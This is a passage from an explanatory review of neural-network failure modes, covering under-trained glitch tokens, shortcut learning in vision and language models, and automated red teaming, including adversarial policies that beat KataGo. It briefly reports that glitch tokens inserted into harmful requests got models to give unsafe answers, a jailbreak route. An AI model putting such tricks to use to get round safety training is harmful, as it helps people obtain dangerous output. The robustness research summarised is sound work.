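One of the models, OLMo, has public training data, so Land and Bartolo could check the ranking against it. The ranking closely tracked how often each token had occurred in training. They also ran the prompts on all 49,575 eligible OLMo tokens and confirmed 191 as glitch tokens. The top 2% of the ranking contained 175 of these, so testing only the top 2% missed about 8%.

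| Model | Vocabulary | Confirmed under-trained | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-NeoX 20B | 50,277 | 10 | 0.02% |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 67 | 0.13% |
| GPT-J | 50,400 | 200 | 0.40% |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 556 | 0.43% |
| Gemma 2B | 256,000 | 3,161 | 1.2% |

The share was typically between 0.1% and 1%. The differences between models support the idea that glitch tokens come from a mismatch between the text used to build the tokenizer and the text used to train the model. GPT-NeoX, whose developers used the same collection for both, has very few. OLMo uses almost the same tokenizer but was trained on different text, and it has well over a hundred. GPT-J uses GPT-2's tokenizer and has three times as many glitch tokens as GPT-2 XL, including " SolidGoldMagikarp", which Land and Bartolo did not confirm in GPT-2. These models also differ in other ways, but a mismatch would produce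 this pattern.

### Testing every entry on three tasks

*GlitchPatch*, by Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), uses a much broader test and finds many more glitch tokens. They asked ten models to repeat every entry in their vocabularies, spell it out character by character, and count its characters. They called an entry a glitch token if the model failed any of the three tasks. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 17.17% of Llama-3.1-8B's vocabulary and 11.86% of the newer Qwen3.8-27B's.

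One of their examples is the single token "fortawesome". Given "fort awesome", which the tokenizer splits into ordinary tokens, the model correctly described it as a library of icons. Without the space, the model described it as a game about building forts. Few people would expect the missing space to matter.

The three-task test also picks up ordinary spelling and counting mistakes, which a model can make on a token that appeared often in its training data. The test's rates therefore can't be compared with Land and Bartolo's. Tang and colleagues also report results under stricter definitions.

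| An entry counts as a glitch token if the model fails | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 11,733 (9.1%) | 16,884 (6.8%) |
| Repetition or spelling | 16,579 (12.9%) | 23,706 (9.5%) |
| Repetition, spelling or length | 22,026 (17.2%) | 29,451 (11.9%) |

The count for repetition alone is about 21 times the 556 tokens that Land and Bartolo confirmed in the closely related Llama 3 8B. Tang and colleagues included fragments of characters, which Land and Bartolo had set aside, and required the answer to match byte for byte. A model that answered "sovereignty" when asked to repeat "ignty" would fail this test, even if it had no trouble with any real word. Tang and colleagues also used one wording and one answer for each task, and switched off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning.

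High pass rates on the length task are weak evidence that its failures are specific to particular tokens. Tang and colleagues use this evidence to defend the task, noting that models pass it on at least 80% to 88% of their vocabularies, but a model that counted short strings correctly and long ones badly would show the same pattern.

### Repair by splitting the token

If a model fails on a string because its token is under-trained, splitting the string into familiar tokens should help. One way to do this is to delete the merge that creates the glitch token. Tang and colleagues fixed 37% of Llama's glitch tokens and 41% of Qwen's this way, but the models then failed on 10% and 6%, respectively, of the entries they had previously passed. For example, the tokenizer builds "Infrastructure" from "rastructure", so deleting the merge for "rastructure" also split "Infrastructure" into pieces.

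GlitchPatch works around glitch tokens without changing the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it searches for sequences of normal tokens that spell the same text, tries the most promising ones on the model, and stores the best in a table. When the glitch token later appears in an input, GlitchPatch replaces it with the stored sequence before the model receives the input. This fixed 85.0% of Llama's glitch tokens and 87.5% of Qwen's on prompts that the search had not used. No normal tokens got worse, because GlitchPatch never replaces them.

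So on most of these strings, whether the model passed depended on where the tokenizer divided the text, which a user can't see. But the repair doesn't show that under-trained embeddings caused every failure. When Tang and colleagues split every glitch token into single characters or bytes, they fixed only 48% of Llama's and 51% of Qwen's. Isolated characters are also unusual inputs, so the split may have caused some failures itself, but some of the others were probably ordinary spelling and counting errors.

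### Reports about GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5

Tang and colleagues write that glitch tokens persist in GPT-5, GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, and cite one source for each. Only the source for GPT-5 clearly describes a glitch token.

In the post *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, Finke (2025) asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", and it answered with a word that apparently means "people" in Malayalam. GPT-5's weights are private, but OpenAI had released those of another model, gpt-oss. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation, that model's vocabulary extends the one used for GPT-4o and o4-mini. Finke reports that GPT-5 uses the same vocabulary, so he could look for tokens with odd embeddings in gpt-oss and try them on GPT-5.

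The suspicious tokens in gpt-oss had unusually long embeddings, so a search for short embeddings would have missed them. GPT-5's reply was also close in meaning to the Abkhaz word. The word's embedding had probably received some training, but too little for the model to reproduce the string.

The source for GPT-6 is a user's bug report on OpenAI's developer forum whose title describes an infinite repetition loop. Language models can also fall into loops on ordinary text, so a loop alone is weak evidence of a faulty vocabulary entry.

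In *Opus 5 Glitch Text* (2026), a user called Hruss found that a short, unfinished-looking prompt made of common words and punctuation could make Claude continue the user's message instead of answering it. One commenter attributed this to confusion about whose turn it was, which seems more plausible than an under-trained token. Some commenters could not reproduce the behaviour, and one reported that Anthropic had since patched its website.

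### Why letter counting was hard

Tokenization also contributed to a failure that people did notice. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, reports that until recently language models could not count the r's in "strawberry". A model does not receive the letters as input, so it must have learned how its tokens are spelled from other text. Models also split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that Claude's tokenizer divides "antidisestablishmentarianism" into nine tokens, while Gemini's and Grok's divide it into five.

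But embeddings do contain some information about spelling. Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026), in *Character Information in Language Models*, examined 16 open models with up to 14 billion weights. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify a word's first, last or most frequent letter from the model's internal vectors, and tested them on new words. The words appeared in a sentence that contained no question about letters. In all 16 models, the probes beat a baseline that used only facts such as the word's length. About 70% of their advantage was already present in the embeddings.

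The probes couldn't recover a word's length in the same way. That information appeared only after the question in the prompt, just before the model answered. To count letters, a model therefore has to combine learned spelling information with a calculation, and either part can go wrong.

The small models tested in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), including versions of Llama-3.2, Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2, counted letters about as accurately as random guessing, which would be right 33% of the time. Larger models had learned the famous strawberry question by November 2025, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots of leading chatbots failing on variants such as misspelled or made-up words. The screenshots confirm these failures but don't give an error rate. The paper's appendix also presents evidence that developers had trained recent models to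 answer the strawberry question.

Results from 2026 are better. With reasoning switched off, Qwen3.8-27B counted the characters correctly in at least 88% of its vocabulary entries. A model that reasons before answering can write a word out one letter at a time, which usually makes each letter a separate token, and then count them. Kelly and colleagues found that extra reasoning helps models much more on text and symbolic tasks, such as reversing and editing strings, than on visual perception. Neither result measures letter counting alone, but the strongest models probably now make few letter-counting mistakes when they can reason before answering.

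### Whether rare strings matter

Glitch tokens probably add very little to the average failure rate for someone who mostly writes ordinary English. They are rare, and a fragment like "rastructure" rarely reaches a model as a separate token because the tokenizer normally merges it into a longer word. Developers can also fix them quickly. By mid-February 2023, weeks after the discovery, ChatGPT no longer failed on the tokens that Rumbelow and Watkins had published.

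The objection is weaker for other users. A token that is rare in the training text may be common in someone's language, or in their work if it names a software package. The Abkhaz word for "population" is an ordinary word to someone who writes in Abkhaz. Tang and colleagues gave five models practical tasks involving glitch tokens, such as answering a question about a named thing, copying text exactly and completing a name in computer code. The models got 45.2% right before the repair and 67.8% after it. But the researchers sampled the tokens from their list of failures, so these figures measure the harm a glitch token does when it occurs, not how often users meet one.

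Fixing one product doesn't remove the cause. Rumbelow and Watkins could still get strange answers from the GPT-3 model after ChatGPT had improved. Developers reuse vocabularies, so the same unhelpful entries can pass to new models. GlitchPatch's table must also be rebuilt whenever the weights change. People seeking unsafe answers have a reason to look for such tokens. When Tang and colleagues inserted them into harmful requests, the models gave unsafe answers to 23.4% of the requests. After the repair, that fell to 6.1% with the visible text unchanged.

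### What testing a whole vocabulary can establish

Testing every entry avoids the need to guess which ones will fail, because an Abkhaz word, a username and half of an English word all get the same test. *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026) describes a 2024 study by Li and colleagues that covered seven models and 182,517 tokens, far more than anyone could choose by hand. Tang and colleagues' three tasks required about 385,000 short answers from Llama-3.1-8B and 745,000 from Qwen3.8-27B, which a computer can collect and mark automatically.

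A complete test also has no sampling error. If a model fails on 6.8% of its entries with one repetition prompt and fixed settings, that is the exact failure rate for that prompt and those settings. A complete test can also find tokens that a quicker method misses, as when Land and Bartolo found 16 OLMo tokens outside the top 2%. Outsiders can run the same test on a commercial model with private weights if its vocabulary list is public.

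The test is complete only for single tokens under the chosen prompts. A token that passes may still fail when the prompt is worded differently or when it appears next to another token. Qwen3.8-27B's vocabulary allows about 62 billion ordered pairs, and there are far too many longer inputs to try one by one, so finding failures among them requires a search.

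## Shortcut learning: failures when a cue is removed or reversed

A shortcut is a cue that works in a network's training data but not in general. A network that relies on one does well while the cue holds and fails when the cue is removed or reversed. People who don't use the cue may find the inputs equally easy in either case. Someone who knows which cues worked in the training data can often predict which inputs the network will fail on, without having to search for them.

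### Why training favours shortcuts

Suppose a developer trains a network to tell cows from camels, using 500 photographs of each. In 950 of the 1,000 photographs, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand. The backgrounds are swapped in the other 50.

Training rewards any cue that lowers the loss. For one photograph, the loss is usually −ln(p), where p is the probability the network gives the right label. A network that gives each animal a probability of 50% has an average loss of 0.69. If it looks only at the background and gives the animal that usually appears there a probability of 95%, its average loss falls to 0.20. Learning what a camel looks like can then lower the loss by at most 0.20, and the network could achieve some of that reduction by memorising the 50 exceptions instead. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (Tsiokos, 2026) also cites research showing that training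 can favour simple features and neglect others.

If the network ends up using only the background, a tester with 1,000 new photographs of the same kind would get these results.

| Test photographs | Classifier's accuracy | Difficulty for people |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95% | Easy |
| Animal blurred, background kept | 95% | Harder |
| Background chosen at random | 50% | Easy |
| Background swapped in every photograph | 5% | Easy |
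| Background swapped only where the classifier was right | 0% | Easy |

Swapping every background reduces accuracy to 5%, because the classifier now gets only the 50 photographs it had originally misclassified right. If the tester leaves those 50 unchanged and swaps the other 950 backgrounds, accuracy falls to 0%. Of these changes, only blurring the animals makes the task harder for people, and it has no effect on the classifier. Real networks usually combine several cues, so their accuracy rarely falls this far.

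### Texture against shape

People can see texture, unlike the non-robust features behind some adversarial examples, but Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues found in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) that people seldom use it to name an object. The researchers made 1,280 pictures, each combining the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and chose from 16 categories, with instructions that favoured neither shape nor texture.

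Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, while four standard networks chose it 17.2% to 42.9% of the time. A cat with elephant skin has no correct label, so these figures measure reliance on shape versus texture, not error rates. But the networks also did much worse than people on silhouettes and line drawings, which have correct labels and little or no texture.

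The networks had little need to learn shape from the training photographs. A network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show most objects' outlines, had the right label among its top five guesses for 70.0% of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues then replaced the texture of every training photograph with the style of a randomly chosen painting. On these pictures, the patch-based network's top-five accuracy was only 10.0%. When they trained ResNet-50 on them, it chose shape 81% of the time, up from 22%. The same network design can therefore learn to use shape or texture, depending on which one predicts the label in training.

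### Word overlap in the HANS test

Language models can learn equally simple rules. In natural language inference, a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected in *Right for the Wrong Reasons* that models answered "yes" whenever the first sentence contained every word of the second. That rule gives the wrong answer for "The doctors visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctors", because the two sentences use the same words but the first doesn't imply the second.

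The rule worked well in MNLI, a standard training dataset, where 2,158 examples supported it and 261 contradicted it. Even those 261 were weak evidence against it, because in 133 of them the first sentence contained a negation that the second lacked. A model could learn to answer "no" to that pattern and keep the rule for everything else.

McCoy and colleagues used templates to write HANS, a test of 30,000 sentence pairs. The overlap rule, or one of two narrower versions of it, gives the right answer on half of the pairs and the wrong answer on the rest. The researchers trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. All four were almost always right where the rule worked. Where it failed, their accuracy was below 10% in most cases, although guessing would have scored 50%. BERT, the strongest of them, scored 84% on MNLI's own test but 0% on the HANS pairs that swapped the subject and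 object.

HANS was harder for people too. Online workers got 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study, though three linguists got 97%. The workers did about equally well whether the right answer was "yes" (75%) or "no" (77%). Someone using these scores to predict the models' results would have expected a moderate drop on both halves of the test, but the models were nearly perfect on one half and scored close to zero on the other.

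Adding 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data, an increase of about 8%, fixed most of these failures. When the researchers left some kinds of sentence out of the additions, BERT handled some of those kinds correctly but failed on others. It scored 0% on passive sentences whose answer was "yes", probably because the passive sentences in the additions all had the answer "no" and BERT had learned this as a new shortcut.

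### X-rays and hospitals

Some shortcuts come from how people collected the data. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues reported in PLOS Medicine that networks trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays could exploit differences between hospitals. The researchers combined images from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where about 34% showed pneumonia, with images from the US National Institutes of Health, where about 1% did.

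One study trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospitals and measured how often it scored an X-ray with pneumonia higher than one without. Pneumonia was more common at one hospital, so ranking images by hospital alone would achieve about 86%, counting ties as half. The network reached 93% on new images from the same two hospitals but about 82% on images from Indiana University. Other networks identified the source hospital for over 99.9% of the images. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate in the training data, the network did about as well on Indiana's images as on new images from the original two. A doctor has no reason to find Indiana's X-rays harder, so asking doctors which images were difficult would not have revealed the problem.

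### How probable the text is

Language models learn mainly by predicting the next word, so they can use how common a piece of text is as a cue even when it is irrelevant to the task. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) used this idea to predict where GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would fail. They expected accuracy to depend on the probability of the task, the output and the input, and tested this on 11 tasks, most of which a simple procedure can solve.

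Task probability is how often examples of a task occur in text. For example, shift ciphers move every letter forward a fixed number of places in the alphabet, and shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are the most common online. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages with each of these shifts, but under 3% with any other shift.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 | Rare version | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | Shift of 3 | 76% | Shift of 2 | 2% |
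| Form a word from a list of words | Join the first letters | 76% | Join the second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Calculate with a formula | Multiply by 9/5, add 32 | 33% | Multiply by 7/5, add 31 | 0% |

The common formula converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. A person who can undo a shift of 3 can also undo a shift of 2, which takes less counting, so human difficulty doesn't predict the gap in the first row. Sorting numbers is a useful check on the explanation because text mentions ascending and descending order about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% on ascending order and 80% on descending. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) found a similar dependence on familiarity in GPT-4o. The model's accuracy stayed steady from the first letter of a message to the third only when the shift was 3 and the words were ordinary English.

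Output probability is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages with a shift of 13 when the hidden sentence was ordinary, but only 13% when it was an improbable string of words. McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

Suppose a message decodes to "a bridge of their owl", and a model that has learned the cipher imperfectly favours "owl" over "own" by nine to one from the letters alone. If "own" is 100 times as likely as "owl" to follow "their", the model should give "owl" a probability of only 9/(9 + 100), or about 8%. If the model had learned the cipher perfectly, the letters would rule out "own", however likely it was to follow "their". A model that has learned the cipher slightly imperfectly will therefore tend to replace a strange right answer with a sensible wrong one, which is also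 harder for a reader to spot.

Input probability mattered less. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences and 11% of improbable ones when using a shift of 13.

The researchers suspect that people show weaker versions of these effects, but they did not give people the same tasks, so the experiments can't establish how large the difference is. GPT-4 was no better at judging what it would find hard. After it answered 15 counting, word-swapping and cipher questions incorrectly, the researchers asked it to rate each question's difficulty from 1 to 10, and it answered 1 every time.

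### Irrelevant information in school mathematics

School mathematics problems usually contain only the numbers needed to solve them, so using every number is another shortcut that works in training. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 school problems into templates so they could change the names and numbers. To test what happens when the shortcut fails, they then added a clause that looked relevant but did not affect the answer.

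In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, which doesn't change the total of 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted them and answered 185. Adding irrelevant clauses like this lowered every tested model's accuracy, by over 65% for the small model Phi-3-mini. Showing models eight worked solutions to the same problem, with different numbers and no irrelevant clause, generally didn't restore their accuracy.

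Mirzadeh and colleagues went further than their evidence when they concluded that language models match patterns and don't reason in any genuine sense. Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, examined the internal calculations of Llama-3.3-70B and found that the model first represents the structure of the problem, then plans the operations, fills in the numbers and calculates the result. Irrelevant clauses disrupted the planning stage, so a model can follow a sensible procedure and still include an irrelevant number in its plan. Qu and Gomes corrected about half of the failures by strengthening a small set of attention heads, the parts of a model that carry information from one position in the text to another.

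### Red herrings in a graduate economics exam

Akimitsu (2026), in *Wrong and More Confident*, ran a larger test with much harder questions. It had 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems, on topics such as monopoly pricing and labour supply, each with one verifiable answer. Akimitsu wrote a second version of each problem with a red herring, a passage that seemed relevant but didn't change the answer. The median problem was 226 words long, and the median red herring was 37 words.

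Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times with a request for a full explanation and five times without one, which produced 45,402 usable answers. Another model, Grok 4.3, marked them against worked solutions. A second marking model agreed with it on 97.6% of a sample.

Average accuracy on the original problems was 58.7%, and the best model reached 83.4%. Adding the red herring lowered average accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, which means the models lost about a fifth of their correct answers. Accuracy fell for 37 of the 38 models, by as much as 27.3 points, and was almost unchanged for the other. Asking the models for an explanation raised accuracy by about six points but didn't reduce the drop caused by the red herring.

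Among the answers that models had to explain, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9%. But the share whose final answer followed from the stated reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. A reader who checked only whether the conclusion followed from the reasoning would rarely notice the problem.

Akimitsu also compared models by whether they reason at length before answering.

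| Type of model | Number | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, red herring | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 23% |
| Has no reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 31% |

The results support the conclusion that reasoning models remain vulnerable, but not Akimitsu's stronger claim that reasoning "confers no protection". Akimitsu bases that claim on the groups' losses in percentage points (11.4, 12.8 and 13.9), which were too similar to tell apart statistically. However, models that reason by default lost a smaller share of their right answers, only five models had no reasoning mode, and the groups differ in more than reasoning. With a red herring, reasoning models' answers also varied more over the five repetitions, while models with no reasoning mode more often repeated the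 same wrong answer.

In separate conversations, the models rated each problem's difficulty from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the original problems by these ratings, from easiest to hardest.

| Model's difficulty rating | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, red herring | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0–4.0 | 66.6% | 49.0% | 26% |
| 4.2–6.5 | 67.7% | 53.4% | 21% |
| 6.6–7.5 | 59.4% | 49.1% | 17% |
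| 7.6–9.5 | 38.1% | 32.0% | 16% |

Even without a red herring, the models' difficulty ratings predicted success poorly. Their correlation with accuracy was −0.185, and they did little more than identify the hardest problems. The red herring reduced accuracy most on problems that the models had rated easy, partly because a model can't do worse on a problem it never solves. Models had failed all ten attempts at the original version for 42.3% of the problems they rated hardest, but only 14.2% of those they rated easiest. When Akimitsu excluded these cases, accuracy still fell less on problems rated harder, but the trend was weaker and no longer clearly distinguishable from chance.

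Adding a red herring also made the models rate a problem as slightly easier, by 0.18 points on average, though this result is only suggestive (p = 0.071). Still, the ratings show little sign that the models treated the extra passage as an obstacle.

No people took the exam, so we don't know whether economists would find the red herrings distracting or which problems they would consider easy. Akimitsu plausibly suggests that human reviewers are least likely to check the problems a model treats as routine, but the experiment didn't test this. The experiment also had no version with neutral filler of the same length, so some of the loss might come from the questions being longer. Qu and Gomes included this control in their study of school problems.

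### Near-perfect averages in a task with known steps

The classifier that relied on backgrounds was wrong on one ordinary photograph in 20, which a tester would notice. A network can have a far smaller average error and still fail badly on particular inputs. Tsiokos showed this with an invented game where the right answer to every input is known, as is every step towards it.

In each round of the game, four records each add a weight to one of five slots. Only the total in slot 1 matters. A total of 12 or less is low, 13 to 23 is neutral, and 24 or more is high. A high total turns a hidden switch on, a low total turns it off, and a neutral total leaves it unchanged. The network has to predict whether the next round's total will be low, neutral or high. When the switch is off, the correct probabilities are 1/2 for low, 1/4 for neutral and 1/4 for high. When it is on, the probabilities for low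 and high are swapped. The network isn't given the totals or the state of the switch, so it has to infer both from the records.

Tsiokos trained three small networks on random play. On new random games, their average error was at most about 0.0003 bits by a standard measure of the distance between predicted and correct probabilities. A predictor with perfect information about the current round but none from earlier rounds had an error of 0.0135 bits.

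Tsiokos then constructed 576 histories, each with one high or low round followed by up to eight neutral ones. To predict correctly, a network had to remember the switch through the neutral rounds. Error on this test was half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted and correct probabilities. The predictions for "on" and "off" differ by

½ × (|1/2 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/4| + |1/4 − 1/2|) = 0.25

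Each network's largest error was about 0.25, as large as if it had the switch in the wrong position. In random play, the chance that the next eight rounds are all neutral is (1/4)⁸, or about 1 in 65,000, so a failure after such a run would hardly affect the average. The failures of Bhatia's puzzle network on nearly solved boards hardly affected its average either. Later networks that trained on long neutral runs made smaller errors, although other settings had changed too. None of the nine met all of Tsiokos's accuracy criteria.

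Other failures clustered around the cutoffs. Tsiokos tested three of the later networks on all 24,435 possible sets of totals. The networks made 473 errors in all, and 433 of them involved slot-1 totals of 11 to 13 or 23 to 25, which occur in under 4% of the possible sets. Someone adding the weights exactly would find a total of 13 no harder to classify than a total of 18. The networks had apparently learned to approximate the total, which is accurate enough except near a cutoff.

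Tsiokos could not explain 19 of the 42 failures on particular histories that he tried to diagnose. These networks also had only about 40,000 weights, and the game can't show how common such failures are in large models.

### Human shortcuts, legitimate cues and newer models

People take shortcuts too. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen mention an experiment in which some readers of a sentence beginning "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust" said that Jerry had played the violin. People also tend to correct implausible sentences into plausible ones, so they might well write "own" for "owl" when decoding a message. If people and a model rely on the same cue, they will struggle with the same inputs, so what people find hard will be a good guide to where the model fails, but it won't be if the model relies on a cue that people don't use.

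Some of these cues are also legitimate. A classifier that uses only the background will be right on 95% of its users' photographs if the background matches the animal in 95% of them. Background can also help when fog hides the animal. A hospital's high rate of pneumonia is real evidence about its patients, but the doctor already knows which hospital it is and wants evidence from the patient's lungs. Whether a cue is a shortcut therefore depends on the deployment distribution and on what the user needs.

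Newer models do better on many of the older tests. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported in 2023 that ViT-22B, a very large vision model, chose shape over texture 87% of the time, much closer to people's 96% than the networks of 2018 were. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the probability tests on OpenAI's o1. It formed words from the second letters of other words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 3% for GPT-4.

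When the researchers made the same tests harder, o1 again had more trouble with rare tasks and improbable text. When every word in a list began with "i", it sorted the list more accurately into alphabetical order than into reverse order. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. It also used far more tokens to join second letters than to join first letters, which is the more common task, even though its accuracy was nearly the same on both. These results are two years old, and current models probably do better on the same items.

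Irrelevant information still caused failures in 2026, as the economics exam shows. *DAGGER* (2026), a study of school mathematics in Bangla, found that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 percentage points when problems contained distracting details. Models not trained to reason lost up to 41 points, so reasoning helped, but it took about five times as many tokens. Altered riddles also still cause errors. In *Humanity's First Exam*, some models answered the familiar version of a riddle instead of the altered one. After developers train models on the old tests, a tester can easily write a new distraction or alter a different riddle.

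## Failures found by automated search

Someone who knows which shortcut a model relies on can write an input that makes the model fail. Automated search, which uses an algorithm or another model to find inputs the model gets wrong, can also uncover failures that nobody has thought of. When the failures concern safety, researchers call this search automated red teaming.

### How a search works

In most searches, a program repeatedly proposes inputs, runs the model on them, scores the results, and uses the scores to propose better inputs.

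Suppose a program searches for sums that a language model gets wrong. It starts with 100 sums and records the probability that the model gives to each correct answer. It keeps the ten sums whose correct answers got the lowest probabilities, makes ten altered copies of each, and tests those. After several rounds it may reach sums that the model gets wrong, even if the model answered all of the first 100 correctly. Attacks on image classifiers follow the same loop, but use the gradient to decide how to change each pixel.

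The search works only if its scores vary by degree. If the program recorded only "right" or "wrong", the first 100 sums would all get the same score, and the program would have no basis for choosing which ten to keep. *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk published by the research institute FAR.AI, describes this problem for very rare behaviours. The speaker's team got a smoother score by sampling from a second model.

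People still make choices that limit what an automated search can find. They choose the starting examples and the allowed changes, so a search that starts with sums in digits and changes only the digits will never produce a sum written in words. They choose the scorer, which might mark "one hundred and five" wrong because it accepts only "105". They also define failure, for instance by deciding whether it includes a right answer with a wrong explanation.

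### An opponent trained to beat one Go program

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, usually 19 by 19. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, a Go program far better than any person, uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate the chance of winning. KataGo also looks ahead through possible continuations. Researchers measure this look-ahead in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move.

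Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of KataGo, a Go program that had learned by playing against itself. The adversary learned only from its own moves. When it looked ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, but it had no access to that network's weights. The adversary's own network started with random weights and would have lost almost every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers began with an early version of KataGo and moved to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

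The first adversary exploited the rule that a game ends when both players pass. It was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without look-ahead. KataGo passed in 247 of 250 sampled games and lost all 247. After its last move before passing, KataGo predicted that it would win by about 135 points on average, when passing would make it lose by about 86.

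Whether this was a failure depends on the rules. The computer rules KataGo trained under gave it no points for areas where the adversary still had stray stones. Human players usually agree to remove such stones before counting, so they might have scored the same board as a win for KataGo.

Wang and colleagues then stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still change the result, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They repeated the search against the patched version and found an adversary whose wins don't depend on which rules are used. It gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring.

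| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | Original | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Original | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Original | 50 | 72% |

At 4,096 visits (search steps) per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer. More search helps, but in five lost positions that the researchers re-examined, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion visits.

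### Why the winning play looks weak

The adversary looks like a beginner to people. In one game that Wang and colleagues analyse, its opening was so poor that KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before the tenth move. KataGo's estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of a game, and often collapsed only one move before KataGo lost the ring. The adversary also lost to a novice on the research team, and it ranked at about novice level after more than 2,300 games on a public server.

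The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and amateurs beat the adversary. A rating system with one number per player cannot represent this cycle. Dreyfuss and Raux, in their model of human projection, assume that people also summarise ability as one quantity. Someone who thinks this way would test a superhuman program against the strongest opponents available and see no point in testing it against a novice.

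People can copy the strategy once they have seen it. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games and then won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. According to Mezha.Media, Pelrine called the strategy "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn. But Pelrine is a strong player, one level below the top amateur ranking according to the Financial Times, and weaker amateurs might not be able to do the same.

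Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before. After they published the strategy, other people used it to beat several leading programs.

A comment on *Go has been un-solved*, an online post about these games, suggests that KataGo had learned something like a shortcut, such as judging whether a group is safe by passing counts of adjacent empty points from stone to stone. This would work in over 99.9% of positions, but when the stones form a ring, the network might count the same points more than once. The commenter was over 70% confident in the general explanation that the failure came from a lack of training examples and KataGo's convolutional design, in which each layer combines information from neighbouring points.

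### How later defences fared

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions containing such rings. The original adversary soon stopped winning, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network, even though the network used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, and it won 47% of games when the network used 4,096 visits.

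In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other defences. They trained KataGo and an adversary in alternation for nine rounds, and they built a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. If KataGo's convolutional design caused the weakness, the transformer program should have resisted the attack.

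| Defence | Visits per move | Win rate of a newly trained adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of alternating training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

Both kinds of extra training were effective against the adversaries they included. After nine rounds, for example, KataGo lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier adversaries. A new adversary could still beat it, usually with a ring of a different size or with different stones inside. People see little difference between these rings and find them about equally easy to defend against, but what KataGo learned from one kind of ring did not reliably carry over to the next.

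One adversary found a weakness unrelated to rings. It got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating an earlier board prevented it from recapturing. The adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, though it won less often when KataGo looked further ahead.

The defences did increase the compute that attacks required. Another new adversary beat the nine-round version in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of the research, reports that the 65% win rate against the December 2023 version fell to 27% at 65,536 visits.

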